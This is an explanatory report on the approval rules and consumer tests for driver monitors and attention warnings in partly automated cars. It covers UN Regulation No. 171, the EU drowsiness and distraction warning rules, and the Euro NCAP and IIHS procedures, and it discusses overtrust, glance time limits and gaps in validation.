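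Takeovers also offer some evidence of how drivers expect the car to brake. Wang and Zhou built a model of how people brake after taking control and applied it to the seconds before they took over. Drivers were more likely to take over when the car was closing on the vehicle ahead faster than a driver following the model would have allowed. Many of them may have been comparing the car's braking with their own, as a driver with well-calibrated trust might. However, accounting for this effect improved the prediction of takeovers only slightly. The clips also include no video of the driver, so it is impossible to tell whether a driver had been watching the road all along or had just looked up.

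### The takeovers that never happened

A takeover log doesn't show when drivers should have taken over but didn't. This is a serious problem for detecting overtrust, because an overtrusting driver takes over too rarely.

Suppose a new owner meets 100 situations in her first month that call for a takeover, and she takes over in 95. In the other five, she does nothing and other drivers get out of the way. By her sixth month she trusts the car more and takes over in only 80 of 100 similar situations. Her log shows 16% fewer takeovers. A carmaker could easily read this as an improvement in the system, because nothing in the log distinguishes a better car from a more complacent driver. Her average takeover may even look better if the 15 that disappeared were the ones in which she used to hesitate.

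AAA, an American motoring organisation, counted notable events in heavy traffic, whether or not the driver took over. According to its *2025 Active Driving Assistance Systems* (2025), one occurred every 3.2 miles on average, and drivers had to intervene in 85% of them. When another vehicle cut in and the system responded inadequately, drivers intervened in 179 of 199 cases. A log of takeovers would have left out the other 20. But AAA's drivers were there to evaluate the cars, so the count doesn't show how often an ordinary owner would have intervened.

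Experiments can also exclude the most informative drivers. Liang and colleagues excluded 16 takeovers from their simulator experiment because the driver had taken control before the request or forgotten to press the button for manual driving. The drivers who took over early may have been the most watchful. At the other extreme, the averages in Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis leave out people who never responded.

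Wang and Zhou included some stretches of driving in which the system stayed on, but chose them for comparison with the takeovers. They note that estimating how likely drivers are to take over would require continuous recordings. Someone would also have to judge, independently of what the driver did, which situations needed a takeover. In the San Antonio crash, the driver neither braked nor steered before the impact, so a log of takeovers would omit the moment when he most needed to take over.

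## What must a driver monitor do to win UN approval?

Takeover logs don't record when a driver should have taken over but didn't, so the car has to detect inattention while the driver is still looking away. In countries that apply UN vehicle rules, paragraph 5.5.4.2 of Regulation No. 171 governs how it does this. The paragraph defines disengagement of the hands and eyes, sets a precise time limit for each warning, and requires a safe stop if the driver ignores them all. It is much less precise about how to check that the monitor works on ordinary people.

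### Hands off, eyes off and eyes back

For the hands, the rule is simple. UNECE treats a driver as disengaged once the hands have left the steering wheel.

The driver counts as visually disengaged when their gaze points away from every area relevant to driving at that moment. The carmaker decides which areas are relevant and when, and lists them in its documents. A side mirror might be relevant during a lane change, for example. UNECE does not let the carmaker ever include the dashboard or instrument panel.

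That exclusion came from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group in Brussels. Its automation specialist, Mütze (2024), explains in *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving* that central screens now show driving information alongside music and apps. Without the exclusion, a carmaker could have classed a long look at the screen as part of driving. The San Antonio driver's last three looks away were all at the central screen. However, the exclusion may soon be relaxed. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a 2026 draft supplement that limits "dashboard consideration" to 3 seconds, which suggests that a brief look at the dashboard could count as driving.

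The monitor must use eye gaze as its main evidence. It may use head posture when it can't determine gaze, or when head posture shows inattention sooner. The order matters because a driver can look down while still facing forward, and a monitor that relied on head posture would miss it. If the monitor temporarily loses track of where the driver is looking, the assistance system must not steer the car out of its lane. UNECE doesn't define how long "temporarily" can last.

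A driver who has looked away counts as engaged again after looking back at a relevant area for at least 200 milliseconds, or longer if the situation requires it. A 200-millisecond look may be enough to notice brake lights, but probably not to judge how fast the gap is closing. The regulation leaves carmakers to decide when to require a longer look.

### From the first warning to the safe stop

The regulation has three kinds of warning. A hands-on request is for the driver to hold the wheel, an eyes-on request is for the driver to look at the road, and a direct control alert is an instruction to immediately take back the steering, or both steering and speed. If none of them works, the car begins a driver unavailability response.

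The table shows the slowest sequence that UNECE permits for a driver who looks away at 130 km/h (36.1 metres per second) and never looks back.

| Latest time after looking away | What the car must do | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Give an eyes-on request | 181 m |
| 8 seconds | Intensify the request, with sound or vibration | 289 m |
| 13 seconds | Give a direct control alert | 469 m |
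| 18 seconds | Begin a safe stop | 650 m |

The first intensified warning is due at eight seconds, and another ten bring the total to 18. If the control alert also comes as late as possible, the driver has five seconds to act on it. A carmaker may warn sooner, skip stages or give several warnings at once.

The car only begins to stop at 650 metres. If it then braked steadily at 3 metres per second squared, it would need another 12 seconds and 217 metres. On motorways, a car that can propose lane changes must also be able to move towards a slower lane or the emergency lane during the stop, where that is possible and safe.

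A driver satisfies a hands-on request by placing a hand on the wheel, an eyes-on request by looking back at the road, and a direct control alert only by taking control. A driver can therefore end the warning sequence with a glance at the road during the first 13 seconds.

The limits are longer for hands off the wheel. The car must first ask the driver to put his hands back on the wheel after five seconds, or after ten if the monitor can confirm that his eyes are on the road. It must add sound or vibration to the request within another ten seconds, and begin the safe stop within ten seconds of that. A driver who watches the road with both hands in his lap could therefore travel for 30 seconds, or 1.1 kilometres, before the car begins to stop.

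This is still much stricter than the older UN rule on steering equipment, Regulation No. 79. Under that rule, as Mütze describes it, the system could wait 15 seconds before its first warning and 30 before sounding an alarm, and it switched itself off after a minute. It checked only for hands on the wheel, and in some cars a weight hung on the wheel was enough to fool it. The newer rule also changes what happens when the driver ignores every warning, which is arguably the bigger improvement. Switching off the steering assistance is a poor response to a driver who has ignored the warnings, since he may not be watching when the car starts to drift.

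The penalty for repeated inattention is mild. If the driver's disengagement has triggered more than one safe stop, the carmaker must block the system until the next time the car starts. A driver who looks up at every eyes-on request could get dozens of warnings on one trip and keep using the system, unless the carmaker had chosen a stricter policy.

UNECE also requires a strategy for drivers who give the car no input for a long time, such as checking that they aren't drowsy. This clause comes closest to covering a driver who watches a stopped car ahead and waits for the automation to brake. She would still pass every check in the paragraph, because she isn't drowsy, her hands are on the wheel and her eyes are on the hazard.

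### Short glances that add up

If a monitor applied only the five-second limit and the 200-millisecond minimum, a driver could avoid every warning while hardly watching the road. He could look away for 4.9 seconds, look back for 0.2, and repeat this for the whole trip, seeing the road for about 2.4 seconds in every minute. The Ford in the San Antonio crash used the same limit and minimum.

UNECE closes this gap with a separate clause that requires carmakers to have strategies for several short looks away in succession. For example, the car can require a longer look at the road before it treats the driver as engaged, or it can issue an eyes-on request immediately. The original text doesn't specify how many glances count, how close together they must be or how much longer the look back should last. The carmaker decides these details and must explain them to the approval authority.

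Two quite different hypothetical designs could satisfy that clause. Monitor A adds up the time spent looking away, warns at five seconds, and resets the total only after the driver has watched the road for two seconds straight. Monitor B warns at the start of the third look away within ten seconds. In San Antonio, the driver looked away for 1.4, 1.6 and 1 second during the last five seconds. Monitor A would have counted 4 seconds and given no warning, unless its total included earlier glances. Monitor B would have warned him at least a second before the impact, which may still have been too late for him to stop. A driver moving between two approved cars could encounter differences this large.

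UNECE allows this freedom because it wants the regulation to be technologically neutral, and a fixed formula might suit one camera and hold back a better one. As a result, we can tell little from a car's approval about how it handles the pattern of glances that preceded a fatal crash.

### How a carmaker shows that the monitor works

The approval authority examines the carmaker's documents, audits its safety case and tests the car, either itself or through a technical service, a testing organisation that acts on its behalf.

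The carmaker's documents must describe the monitor and its warning strategy, the areas that count as relevant to driving, and the rule for blocking the system after repeated disengagement. They must also include evidence that the monitoring and warnings work. The carmaker can keep some of the supporting analysis confidential on its premises, where the authority may inspect it.

In the audit, the authority judges whether the carmaker's safety case is understandable and logical, and whether the carmaker has completed suitable checks. The case must cover reasonably foreseeable misuse. The authority also examines how the carmaker manages safety throughout the product's life.

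The physical tests are very specific about the car's own behaviour. In one, the test car drives at 70 km/h behind another vehicle travelling at 50 km/h. The lead vehicle changes lanes three seconds before it would hit a stationary target, leaving the target in the test car's path. The authority runs each basic test at least twice and allows one repeat if a run fails. It performs the tests itself or watches the carmaker perform them.

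UNECE prescribes nothing comparable for the driver monitor. The authority must check "a number of scenarios", agreed with the carmaker, and verify that the monitor and its warnings perform effectively. Each requirement needs at least a track test or a check on public roads. The regulation doesn't specify how many people to test the monitor on, whether any should wear glasses, or how dark it should be. Mütze also questions how well these monitors cope with the full variety of drivers and conditions.

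An authority could check the time limits with a spot test. A test driver switches the system on and stares at the passenger footwell while a colleague times each warning. This would show that the camera detects that gaze from that person and that the warnings arrive on time. But a long, deliberate stare is unlike the glances of an owner reading a message, who looks down and up again, perhaps without moving her head.

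Neither the audit rules nor the test rules require ordinary drivers to take part. This makes sense for many of the tests. Whether the car brakes for a stationary target, for example, shouldn't depend on the person behind the wheel, and UNECE instructs testers to keep the driver's input from affecting the result. A carmaker could include an experiment with volunteers in its evidence of effectiveness, but it doesn't have to. The original text doesn't define "evidence", though GlobalAutoRegs reports that a 2026 draft supplement would add a definition.

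Under a separate requirement, carmakers must have strategies to "avoid driver overreliance". They demonstrate this by meeting the rules on driver information, monitoring and warnings, so no one has to check whether drivers actually come to rely on the car too much.

The lane-change test for approval checks the car but not the driver's response. When Victor and colleagues tested drivers in almost the same event on a track, more than a quarter crashed while looking straight at the obstacle. For approval, the carmaker declares the highest speed at which the system can avoid such a collision and must show that it succeeds in at least 90% of the corresponding tests. A driver who has watched the car brake correctly nine times is unlikely to expect it to fail on the tenth, and above the declared speed the system may be unable to avoid the collision.

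There is a similar gap in what UNECE calls controllability. The driver must be able to step in safely whatever the system does, and the carmaker must allow for the driver's potential reaction time, but the regulation sets no figure for that time. In the earlier invented example, the median driver took 2.5 seconds to take over and the slowest 5% took more than 5.7 seconds, so a design that is controllable for the median driver may not be for the slowest drivers. The authority checks some scenarios at the system's limits, including objects that are hard to detect, but it does not have to use drivers who have grown used to the system.

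On public roads, the authority chooses the route, the time of day and the conditions. The route should include places where the system is likely to perform poorly, such as tight bends or points where the conditions it can handle suddenly end. Dangerous events and system failures are tested only on the track. The road test has no minimum length, as long as it is long enough to assess the system, and it can take place in just one country. Someone who drives the car for a day as part of an assessment has little opportunity to become complacent.

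The approval rules do address drivers' ignorance of the system's limits, which is one cause of overtrust. The carmaker must declare the maximum speed at which the system can avoid a stationary vehicle, and must give drivers free, plain-language information about what the system can and can't do. Ford's manual didn't mention the 65 mph limit on braking for stationary vehicles, an omission that would be hard to defend under these rules. Still, Beggiato and colleagues found that drivers forget limits they read about but never experience.

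Regulators have studied monitors and drivers outside the approval process. A document listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *DCAS testing campaign* presented a driver monitoring campaign to the group that drafts the regulation. In 2025, according to GlobalAutoRegs' list of UN documents, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre gave the same group two studies, one of how effective the monitors are and one of how drivers react. A carmaker doesn't have to repeat any of this research to win approval.

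### Is five seconds too long?

Before the January 2024 vote on the original text, Mütze argued that five seconds was too long for a first warning. He cited a 2006 study of everyday driving by Klauer and colleagues, in which looking away for more than two seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. The EU's separate rule on distraction warnings allows 3.5 seconds at higher speeds, plus another 1.5 in exceptional situations. According to Mütze, Regulation No. 171 simplified this to five seconds in every situation. He asked for 3.5 seconds, or preferably two, but the limit stayed at five.

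At 130 km/h, the car travels 72 metres in two seconds, 126 metres in 3.5 and 181 metres in five. The two-second figure may not apply fully to a Level 2 car, because Klauer and colleagues studied people who were driving for themselves. With the assistance on, the car keeps its lane and distance while the driver looks away, so most two-second glances probably carry less risk. If the system fails without warning during the glance, the risk is greater, because nobody is driving.

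A shorter limit would also produce more warnings, and drivers might learn to glance up just in time to avoid them. A shorter limit would not have helped in San Antonio, where the driver's final three looks away each lasted less than two seconds. For such a driver, a firm rule on repeated glances would matter more than a shorter limit on each glance.

### Hands-off driving and manoeuvres that the car starts

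The original regulation reserved sections for hands-off driving but left them blank. In 2024, before the UN had filled them in, the EU exempted Ford and BMW from its hands-on rules so that they could sell hands-off systems (Mütze, 2024, *Risks of hands-off driving and system-initiated lane changes*).

The first major revision, known as the 01 series of amendments, took effect on 26 September 2025, after the six-month period for objections described in a notice from the United Nations (2025). It lets some systems withhold the hands-on request and some start a manoeuvre, such as a lane change, without the driver's confirmation. In the text published in the Official Journal of the European Union (2025), the system may start such a manoeuvre only on a motorway or its slip roads, and only while hands-on requests remain in force.

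The revision adds several safeguards for manoeuvres that the car starts:

- The driver must have time to reject the manoeuvre.
- The monitor must have seen the driver look in the appropriate direction beforehand.
- The car may not begin within seven seconds of an eyes-on request, which is 253 metres at 130 km/h.
- While parked, the car must ask the driver to confirm that they have read and understood the information about the system.

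The second of these tests attention better than anything in the original text. It checks whether the driver has looked where the manoeuvre requires, which is harder to satisfy by habit than a general look ahead. The last is weaker. The car must show the question at least once a month, or every three months if it can tell its users apart. But it can stop showing it to a driver it recognises as having already answered, so a trusting owner could press "confirm" in the first week and never see the question again.

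Cars that use either of the new freedoms must also handle more by themselves. Within the regulation's test conditions, they have to avoid a collision when the vehicle ahead slows down or suddenly leaves the lane, and when another vehicle cuts in. On motorways they must try to respond to roadworks, closed lanes and toll stations, if only by warning the driver. This should leave fewer failures for the driver to catch, but it may also make each remaining one more surprising.

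A second revision, the 02 series, goes further. The UN working party endorsed it in January 2026 and the treaty's administrative committee adopted it in June, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). Amendments bind countries only after a six-month period for objections, so the 2025 revision was still the latest in force at the start of December 2026.

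| | Original text (2024) | 01 series (2025) | 02 series (adopted June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-off driving | Not allowed | Motorways | Motorways |
| Manoeuvres the car starts, hands on | Not allowed | Motorways | All road types |
| Manoeuvres the car starts, hands off | Not allowed | Not allowed | Motorways |

GlobalAutoRegs reports that the 02 series also strengthens the requirements for monitoring and warnings.

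Carmakers want to extend hands-off driving beyond motorways. In May 2026 their international association, OICA, proposed rules for "highway-like" roads. GlobalAutoRegs describes these as having at least two lanes, a speed limit of 80 km/h or more, a physical barrier between opposing traffic, and no junctions or crossings at road level. Unlike motorways, they can be open to cyclists and pedestrians. OICA's proposal included a new test with a bicycle travelling along the road, but Norway's expert asked what safety benefit the concept would bring.

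### Can a camera replace hands on the wheel?

The drafters of the amendments had limited evidence on how drivers behave under earlier versions of the regulation. In January 2025, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and the United Kingdom asked for information about experience with existing systems. A year later, China's representative asked whether anyone had evaluated the safety of the regulation before amending it again, and Norway's representative asked a similar question. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026), the chair of the drafting group answered that each revision added new uses and was not meant to fix safety deficiencies in the previous one. The chair of the working party said it would welcome safety data from all delegations.

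That answer explains the timetable but doesn't address the concern. A version may have no known deficiencies because it is safe, or because too few approved cars have been on the road for long enough to reveal any.

The best argument for hands-off driving is that having hands on the wheel is poor evidence of attention. A driver can rest one hand on the wheel and read a phone in the other. A camera that tracks the driver's eyes measures attention more directly, so a car that requires eyes on the road might be only slightly less safe if it allows hands off the wheel. Some evidence from earlier experiments fits this view. When Super Cruise prompted drivers to take over, those with their hands off the wheel began steering only 0.6 seconds later than the others. The drivers who crashed in Victor and colleagues' experiment had their hands on the wheel, so holding it didn't correct their belief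 that the car would brake.

The case for hands-off driving is weaker when the car gives no warning. In Hussain and colleagues' experiment, hands-off drivers then took 4.8 seconds longer to begin steering than hands-on drivers. A driver holding the wheel may feel that the steering has gone wrong, and a camera can't replace that feedback. One experiment isn't enough to settle the size of the effect, but failures without warning are the kind that matter most at Level 2.

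ETSC objects to hands-off driving on broader grounds in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026). It argues that drivers naturally become less attentive as systems improve, and that looking at the road doesn't show that a driver is paying attention. It also complains that drivers remain fully responsible for manoeuvres the car initiates, and that the EU has no central agency to investigate crashes involving these systems.

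Mütze argues that regulators make a human supervise the car because the car has limits, then add a camera to supervise the human because humans are bad at supervising. The camera can't detect whether the driver is thinking about the road, so the original problem remains. At Level 2, he would ban hands-off driving and non-emergency manoeuvres started by the car until scientists agree that they are safe. Carmakers could offer the same comforts at Level 3, where the system takes responsibility for driving.

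He points out that a Level 2 car that changes lanes by itself looks almost the same to an ordinary driver as a Level 3 car. This is a good argument that drivers can confuse the two, since they judge a system by what it does and rarely by its legal category. It is less convincing as evidence that a ban would make people safer, because many buyers would probably go on using hands-on Level 2 systems, which drivers in the experiments also overtrusted.

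Mütze also discusses a hypothesis from a study of Tesla drivers, that Autopilot's frequent mistakes kept them attentive. He replies that, if this is right, safe supervision depends on a system that fails regularly, and no regulator could require one. The hypothesis also points to a weakness in approving each revision by the car's performance, because a system that passes more of the tests gives its driver fewer reasons to keep watching.

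### China's own standard

China is writing its own national standard for what its regulators call combined driver assistance, the equivalent of Level 2. In January 2026, its representative told the UN working party that China was following Regulation No. 171 closely while developing the standard. GlobalAutoRegs also reports a disagreement over where hands-off driving should be possible. In May, China's expert said the idea of a "highway-like" road was incompatible with its road classification system.

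A monitor that satisfies the UN rule may therefore face different conditions in China, even if the two sets of rules are similar. Two Chinese standards bodies also told the working party that the UN rules lack specific requirements and tests for parking functions. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the bodies expected China to approve separate standards for assisted parking by the end of 2026 and for automated parking in early 2027.

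## How are drowsiness and distraction warnings approved in the EU?

UN Regulation No. 171 covers only cars with Level 2 assistance, but the EU's General Safety Regulation of 2019 requires two driver warnings in new cars, vans, buses and lorries with or without it. The drowsiness and attention warning alerts drivers who seem sleepy, and the advanced driver distraction warning alerts drivers who look down for too long. Carmakers have had to fit the drowsiness warning to every new vehicle since July 2024 and the distraction warning since July 2026. To get the drowsiness warning approved, a carmaker tests it on people who are actually getting sleepy. The official test of the distraction warning uses a driver who looks away on instruction.

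### Detecting a sleepy driver

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021) sets the rules for the drowsiness warning. The drowsiness monitor must switch on above 70 km/h and work by day and night, at least on multi-lane roads with visible lane markings. The European Commission gave less weight to town driving because fatigue mostly builds up on long drives at a constant speed, and because drivers in towns steer too irregularly for current monitors to assess.

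Many drowsiness monitors estimate sleepiness from the driving alone, because sleepy people make fewer small steering corrections and more large, sudden ones, and their cars drift more within the lane. Carmakers may add a camera to watch the driver. They can let the driver mute the warnings but not switch off the monitor, and the warnings normally return the next time the car starts.

Testers need a separate measure of sleepiness to check whether a monitor is right. The Commission chose the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale (KSS), on which people rate their own sleepiness from 1 (fully alert) to 9 (struggling hard not to fall asleep). The monitor must warn at level 8, when the driver is sleepy and making some effort to stay awake. It may also warn at level 7, when the driver is sleepy but making no effort to stay awake.

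TRL, a British transport research company that advised the Commission, had recommended a warning at level 7. *General Safety Regulation* (Huysamen, Collins and Wardle, 2021), a TRL study of driver monitoring at automation Levels 3 and 4, gives three reasons: signs of drowsy driving are already present at level 7, most fatigue-related crashes seem to happen at level 8 or above, and fatigue experts advised a warning at 7. A working group that helps the Commission prepare vehicle rules suggested level 8 instead, and the Commission adopted it. If TRL was right about the crashes, a warning at level 8 may come when the driver is already in danger. But more drivers might dismiss a warning at level 7 because they don't yet feel they are fighting sleep.

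### Validation with drowsy people

The Commission concluded that neither a fixed set of tests nor a programmable machine could fully reproduce how a sleepy person drives. The carmaker therefore has to validate the drowsiness monitor on at least ten people who did not help develop it. They drive in a simulator or on a real road. On the road, a safety backup, such as a second driver with dual pedals, steps in if they become too sleepy to drive safely.

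Participants rate their sleepiness about every five minutes. The Commission recommends muting the monitor's warnings, because a warning might wake a participant up before the next rating. The table shows how the carmaker counts some typical sequences.

| Successive ratings | If the monitor warns | If it does not warn |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 7, 7 | Detection | Not a miss |
| 7, 8, 8 | Detection | Miss |
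| 7, 8, 7 | Detection | Not a miss |
| 7, 8, 6 | Detection | Data excluded as unreliable |

The monitor's sensitivity is the share of drowsy episodes that it detects:

sensitivity = detections / (detections + misses)

The carmaker calculates this for each participant, and the average must be above 40% in a simulator or 35% on an open road. The monitor can take up to 30 minutes to adapt to the driver's normal steering, and results from this learning phase don't count, even though many trips are shorter than that.

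A weakness of self-ratings is that sleepy people have to judge their own sleepiness. *Driver impairment at night and its relation to physiological sleepiness* (2008) argued that studies of sleepiness detectors need a physiological reference, and tested one based on brain waves and other signals in 19 people during a 45-minute simulated drive. The Commission allows carmakers to replace self-ratings with brain recordings, eyelid closure or video ratings by at least three sleep experts, if they can show that the measure is equivalent to the KSS.

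### What a pass leaves undetected

A monitor that barely passes the test misses almost 60 of every 100 drowsy episodes in a simulator, or about 65 if tested on the road. A miss means that no warning came within roughly ten minutes, so some of these drivers may still get one later.

The average can also hide large differences between people. Suppose each of ten participants has one drowsy episode and the monitor detects five of them. It passes with a detection rate of 50%, even if it always works for those five people and never for the others. With so few episodes, luck also affects the result. A monitor that detects only 30% of episodes in the long run would detect at least five of ten about 15% of the time.

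The Commission offers an alternative criterion, which it prefers because it protects drivers more equally. Statistically, 95% of participants must have a sensitivity above 20%. If sensitivities follow a bell curve, the average must then exceed

20% + 1.645 × the standard deviation

The average has to be about 53% if the standard deviation is 20 percentage points, but 36.5% is enough if it is 10 points. A carmaker only has to meet one of the two criteria, so a monitor that works well for some people and badly for others can still pass on its average.

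The way carmakers count level 7 makes the test even easier to pass. Suppose 20 people take part. Ten reach level 7 but go no higher, and ten reach level 8 and stay there. The monitor warns three people in each group, or 30% of participants. The three warnings at level 7 count as detections, but the calculation leaves out the seven people at level 7 who got no warning. The monitor therefore passes with six detections in 13 episodes, or 46%.

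The Commission set a low requirement because drowsiness affects people differently and the technology was still immature. In a later TRL review, *Status of Driver State Monitoring Technologies and Validation Methods*, Deans, Guy and colleagues (2025) add that the aim was to get existing kinds of monitor into every vehicle, not to force carmakers to develop new ones. Suppliers and fleet operators told them in interviews that modern systems could meet stricter requirements. Researchers have reported accuracies of 72% to nearly 100% for camera-based detectors, but mostly in laboratories, and many of the datasets showed people pretending to be sleepy.

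### Where and how long a driver may look

The distraction warning depends on the direction of the driver's gaze, so in practice it requires a camera. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023), which belong to Regulation 2023/2590, divide the driver's surroundings into three areas:

- Area 1 is the roof and anything more than 55 degrees to the left or right of straight ahead.
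- Area 2 is the windscreen and windows, plus a margin of 10 degrees around them.
- Area 3 is anything more than 30 degrees below the driver's eye level that does not fall in Area 1 or 2.

Only a gaze into Area 3 has to trigger a warning. At 50 km/h or more, the car must warn after 3.5 seconds, and between 20 and 50 km/h after 6 seconds. The car is allowed another 1.5 seconds when something about the driver, the car or the surroundings makes the gaze harder to track. Because the time limit changes at 50 km/h, a car travelling at 49 km/h covers 82 metres before the warning is due, compared with 49 metres at 50 km/h.

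The Commission defines the areas by their direction from the driver's eyes. Area 3 includes the driver's lap, where many people hold a phone, but a phone in front of the windscreen falls in Area 2. The driver in the Philadelphia crash, who had probably been using a phone at the top of the steering wheel, might therefore have received no warning even if the camera had worked perfectly. A car also does not have to warn a driver who stares out of a side window.

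The Commission also does not require warnings for repeated short glances, though carmakers may add them. The car must ignore gaze shifts lasting less than 50 milliseconds, and the carmaker may set a longer tolerance, but a longer look up can restart the count towards a warning. A driver who looks down for three seconds at a time could therefore do so for the whole trip without a warning. The glances before the San Antonio crash would not have triggered one either.

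The Commission had little agreement to build on in deciding when a driver counts as distracted. In *Technical support to assess the upgrades necessary to the advanced driver distraction warning systems*, a study by TRL and the German engineering company fka, Laxton, Oliveira and colleagues (2022) found no consensus on how long a glance must last or whether to include repeated short ones. Some researchers treated drivers as distracted after only two seconds, while carmakers were still struggling to make their monitors reliable at longer limits.

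### A gaze on instruction

The spot test requires only one driver. By default, the driver wears no glasses, hat or mask and has no facial hair except eyebrows. The driver's eyes must also be close to the position the carmaker assumed when designing the car. The carmaker may allow more variety.

The Commission lists 14 zones, including the driver's knees and lap, the passenger footwell, the instrument cluster and the central screen. Testers check each zone that the car has and that lies in Area 3. The carmaker proposes the exact points. Once the monitor has classified the driver as attentive for at least 15 seconds, the driver looks at one point until the warning comes, or until three seconds after it was due. The testers do this at 20–35 km/h and again at 50–65 km/h, allowing an extra half-second for measurement error. If no warning comes, they repeat the test up to twice, each time with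 a different distracted action. The car fails if any single point fails all three attempts.

This pass mark is much harder to reach than the one for drowsiness. Testing 14 points at two speeds gives 28 measurements. A monitor that detects each gaze half the time, by chance, would have an 87.5% chance of passing any one measurement within three attempts, but only about a 2% chance of passing all 28. A monitor that detects 80% of gazes would pass all 28 about 80% of the time.

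The carmaker must also submit evidence from repeated tests with drivers who represent part of the EU's driving population, but the Commission doesn't set a minimum number of drivers or a required detection rate. Laxton and colleagues had been unable to propose a test for a wide enough range of people because there was too little systematic research and carmakers had limited experience with the technology. They also considered it unsafe to ask people to act distracted in ordinary traffic, even though road studies give the most realistic data.

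### Real sleepiness and acted distraction

A held gaze at the footwell is easy to recognise, and testers know exactly when it begins, while sleepiness develops gradually and looks different from person to person. The two pass marks therefore don't show that distraction monitors are better than drowsiness monitors. A 40% detection rate among people who were really sleepy may be more informative than a perfect score among people told where to look.

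The spot test can't show how many real distractions the monitor misses, because the tester isn't distracted. The drowsiness procedure gives at least a rough estimate of misses, and it shows that an approval rule can require testing with people whose state changes during the test.

China's recommended national standard instead tests for signs of drowsiness with a robot, according to Deans and colleagues. The robot has a movable head, eyes and mouth, and it closes its eyes, yawns and imitates phone use and smoking in a stationary car. The monitor must reach at least 95% for both detection and accuracy. In a separate test with a real driver, it must recognise at least two-thirds of the behaviours. The robot test is easy to repeat exactly, but it only checks whether the camera recognises signs such as yawning, and an alert driver can yawn too.

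The EU procedures also cover only a single trip. The Commission bars the distraction monitor from identifying the driver, and lets both monitors continuously record and keep only the data they need to function. These privacy rules are sensible, but they make it hard for either monitor to detect that an owner looks away more each week. Other systems in the car may use the same camera for other purposes if they comply with data protection law.

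### False alarms

Both regulations require carmakers to keep errors low, but neither sets a numerical limit on false alarms. A drowsiness monitor that warned every driver every five minutes would detect every drowsy episode and so exceed the required 40%. An authority could still reject that design under the general requirements, but it would have no false-alarm limit to apply to a less extreme one.

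Drowsiness is rare, so false alarms can outnumber correct warnings even when the false alarm rate is low. Suppose drivers spend 1,000 hours on the road and become drowsy ten times. A monitor with 40% sensitivity gives four correct warnings. If it also gives one false alarm every ten hours, there are 100 false alarms, and only about one warning in 26 is correct. Drivers may reasonably learn to ignore or mute it. If a quarter of drivers mute the warnings, the share of drowsy episodes that lead to an audible warning falls from 40% to 30%.

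Huysamen and colleagues consulted experts about monitors for Levels 3 and 4, and several recommended testing specificity as well as sensitivity. Specificity is the share of periods when the driver is alert in which the monitor correctly gives no warning. Euro NCAP already recommends limits on false alarms. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the UN adopted its own drowsiness regulation in March 2026, based on the EU text. Deans and colleagues had reported that the first UN version would be no stricter than the EU's, and suggested that a later version could limit false alarms.

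### With lane centring switched on

Neither regulation requires a test with lane centring active. This is a serious omission for drowsiness monitors based on steering, because lane centring makes the small steering corrections itself, so a sleepy driver's car may drive as steadily as an alert driver's. Deans and colleagues cite a 2024 review for NHTSA that found steering input unsuitable for detecting drowsiness at Level 2 for this reason. A camera could still detect drooping eyelids, but the EU does not require the drowsiness monitor to use one.

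Drivers may also be more likely to get sleepy when the car is driving itself. Huysamen and colleagues reviewed several studies in which people were drowsier during automated driving than during manual driving. They also found evidence that automation can impair drivers' judgement of whether they are fit to drive, which would make self-ratings less reliable as well. Their review covered Levels 3 and 4, and a Level 2 driver, who has to watch the road, may respond differently. A carmaker can get approval without testing whether this is so.

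The distraction warning is allowed to switch itself off while Level 2 assistance is active if the assistance has its own "appropriate" driver monitor. The limits in UN Regulation No. 171 then apply. They cover more directions of gaze, including a long look out of a side window, but a driver can look down at a phone for 1.5 seconds longer before the first warning.

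## How do Euro NCAP and IIHS test attention?

Consumer ratings can have stricter requirements for driver monitors than approval rules do, because a car with a bad rating can still be sold. Euro NCAP expects a warning after the driver looks away for three to four seconds, compared with five under UN Regulation No. 171, and it also tests repeated short glances. IIHS tests monitors while the automation is steering. Both organizations use spot tests rather than studies of ordinary drivers.

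### What the ratings were built to do

Euro NCAP's procedure grew out of work at Thatcham Research in Britain. In *Development of a Direct Driver Status Monitoring Assessment Scheme* (2023), Grover and Avery wanted an objective, repeatable way to compare driver monitors and to guide carmakers developing them. They concentrated on signs a camera could observe, such as the direction of the face and eyes and whether the eyes were open, and left out daydreaming and other cognitive distraction. They thought the "ultimate achievement" for the technology would be a monitor that could tell whether a driver had correctly interpreted what they saw.

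Grover and Avery also expected the main benefit to come from cars using information about the driver's state to adjust how early they brake or warn of a collision, rather than from attention warnings.

IIHS (2022) announced its programme as a rating of the safeguards that help drivers of partly automated cars stay focused. When it published the first results two years later, it said it wanted to reduce deliberate misuse and prolonged lapses of attention. Neither organisation set out to measure drivers' trust, so it is fairer to judge their tests by how well they assess the kinds of inattention they cover.

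### From the dossier to the test track

Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) lists the requirements and points, and its *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026), also known as SD-202, describes how laboratories should check them. Driver monitoring is now worth 25 points. According to Auto Express, drowsiness and distraction alerts were worth two points before 2026.

At least two months before testing, the carmaker must submit a dossier showing that the monitor works for men and women from their teens to age 80, for every skin tone, and in light from bright day to near darkness. The monitor must also work when the driver wears a face mask. It may stop working if the driver wears a cap or very dark sunglasses, but it must then alert the driver within ten seconds. Most of the evidence on how well the monitor works for different people therefore comes from the carmaker,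 and the laboratory checks a sample of the claims.

On the track, the test driver first drives attentively for at least a minute so that the monitor can identify them. For the warning tests, they drive in a straight line at 20 to 80 km/h, watch the road for four seconds, and then look away or close their eyes. In each test they wear a randomly chosen accessory: a baseball cap, a close-fitting hat, dark sunglasses or a face mask. In the EU's approval test, the driver wears none of these by default.

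| Driver state | What the test driver does | When the warning is due | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long distraction | Looks away once, for up to 5 seconds | After 3–4 seconds, as the carmaker declares | 0.2 seconds |
| Short distraction | Looks away repeatedly, with only brief looks back | At the total the carmaker declares, for example 10 seconds within 30 | 2 seconds either way |
| Phone use | Looks repeatedly at a phone position | As for short distraction | 2 seconds either way |
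| Microsleep | Closes their eyes for up to 4 seconds | After 1–2 seconds, as the carmaker declares | 0.2 seconds |
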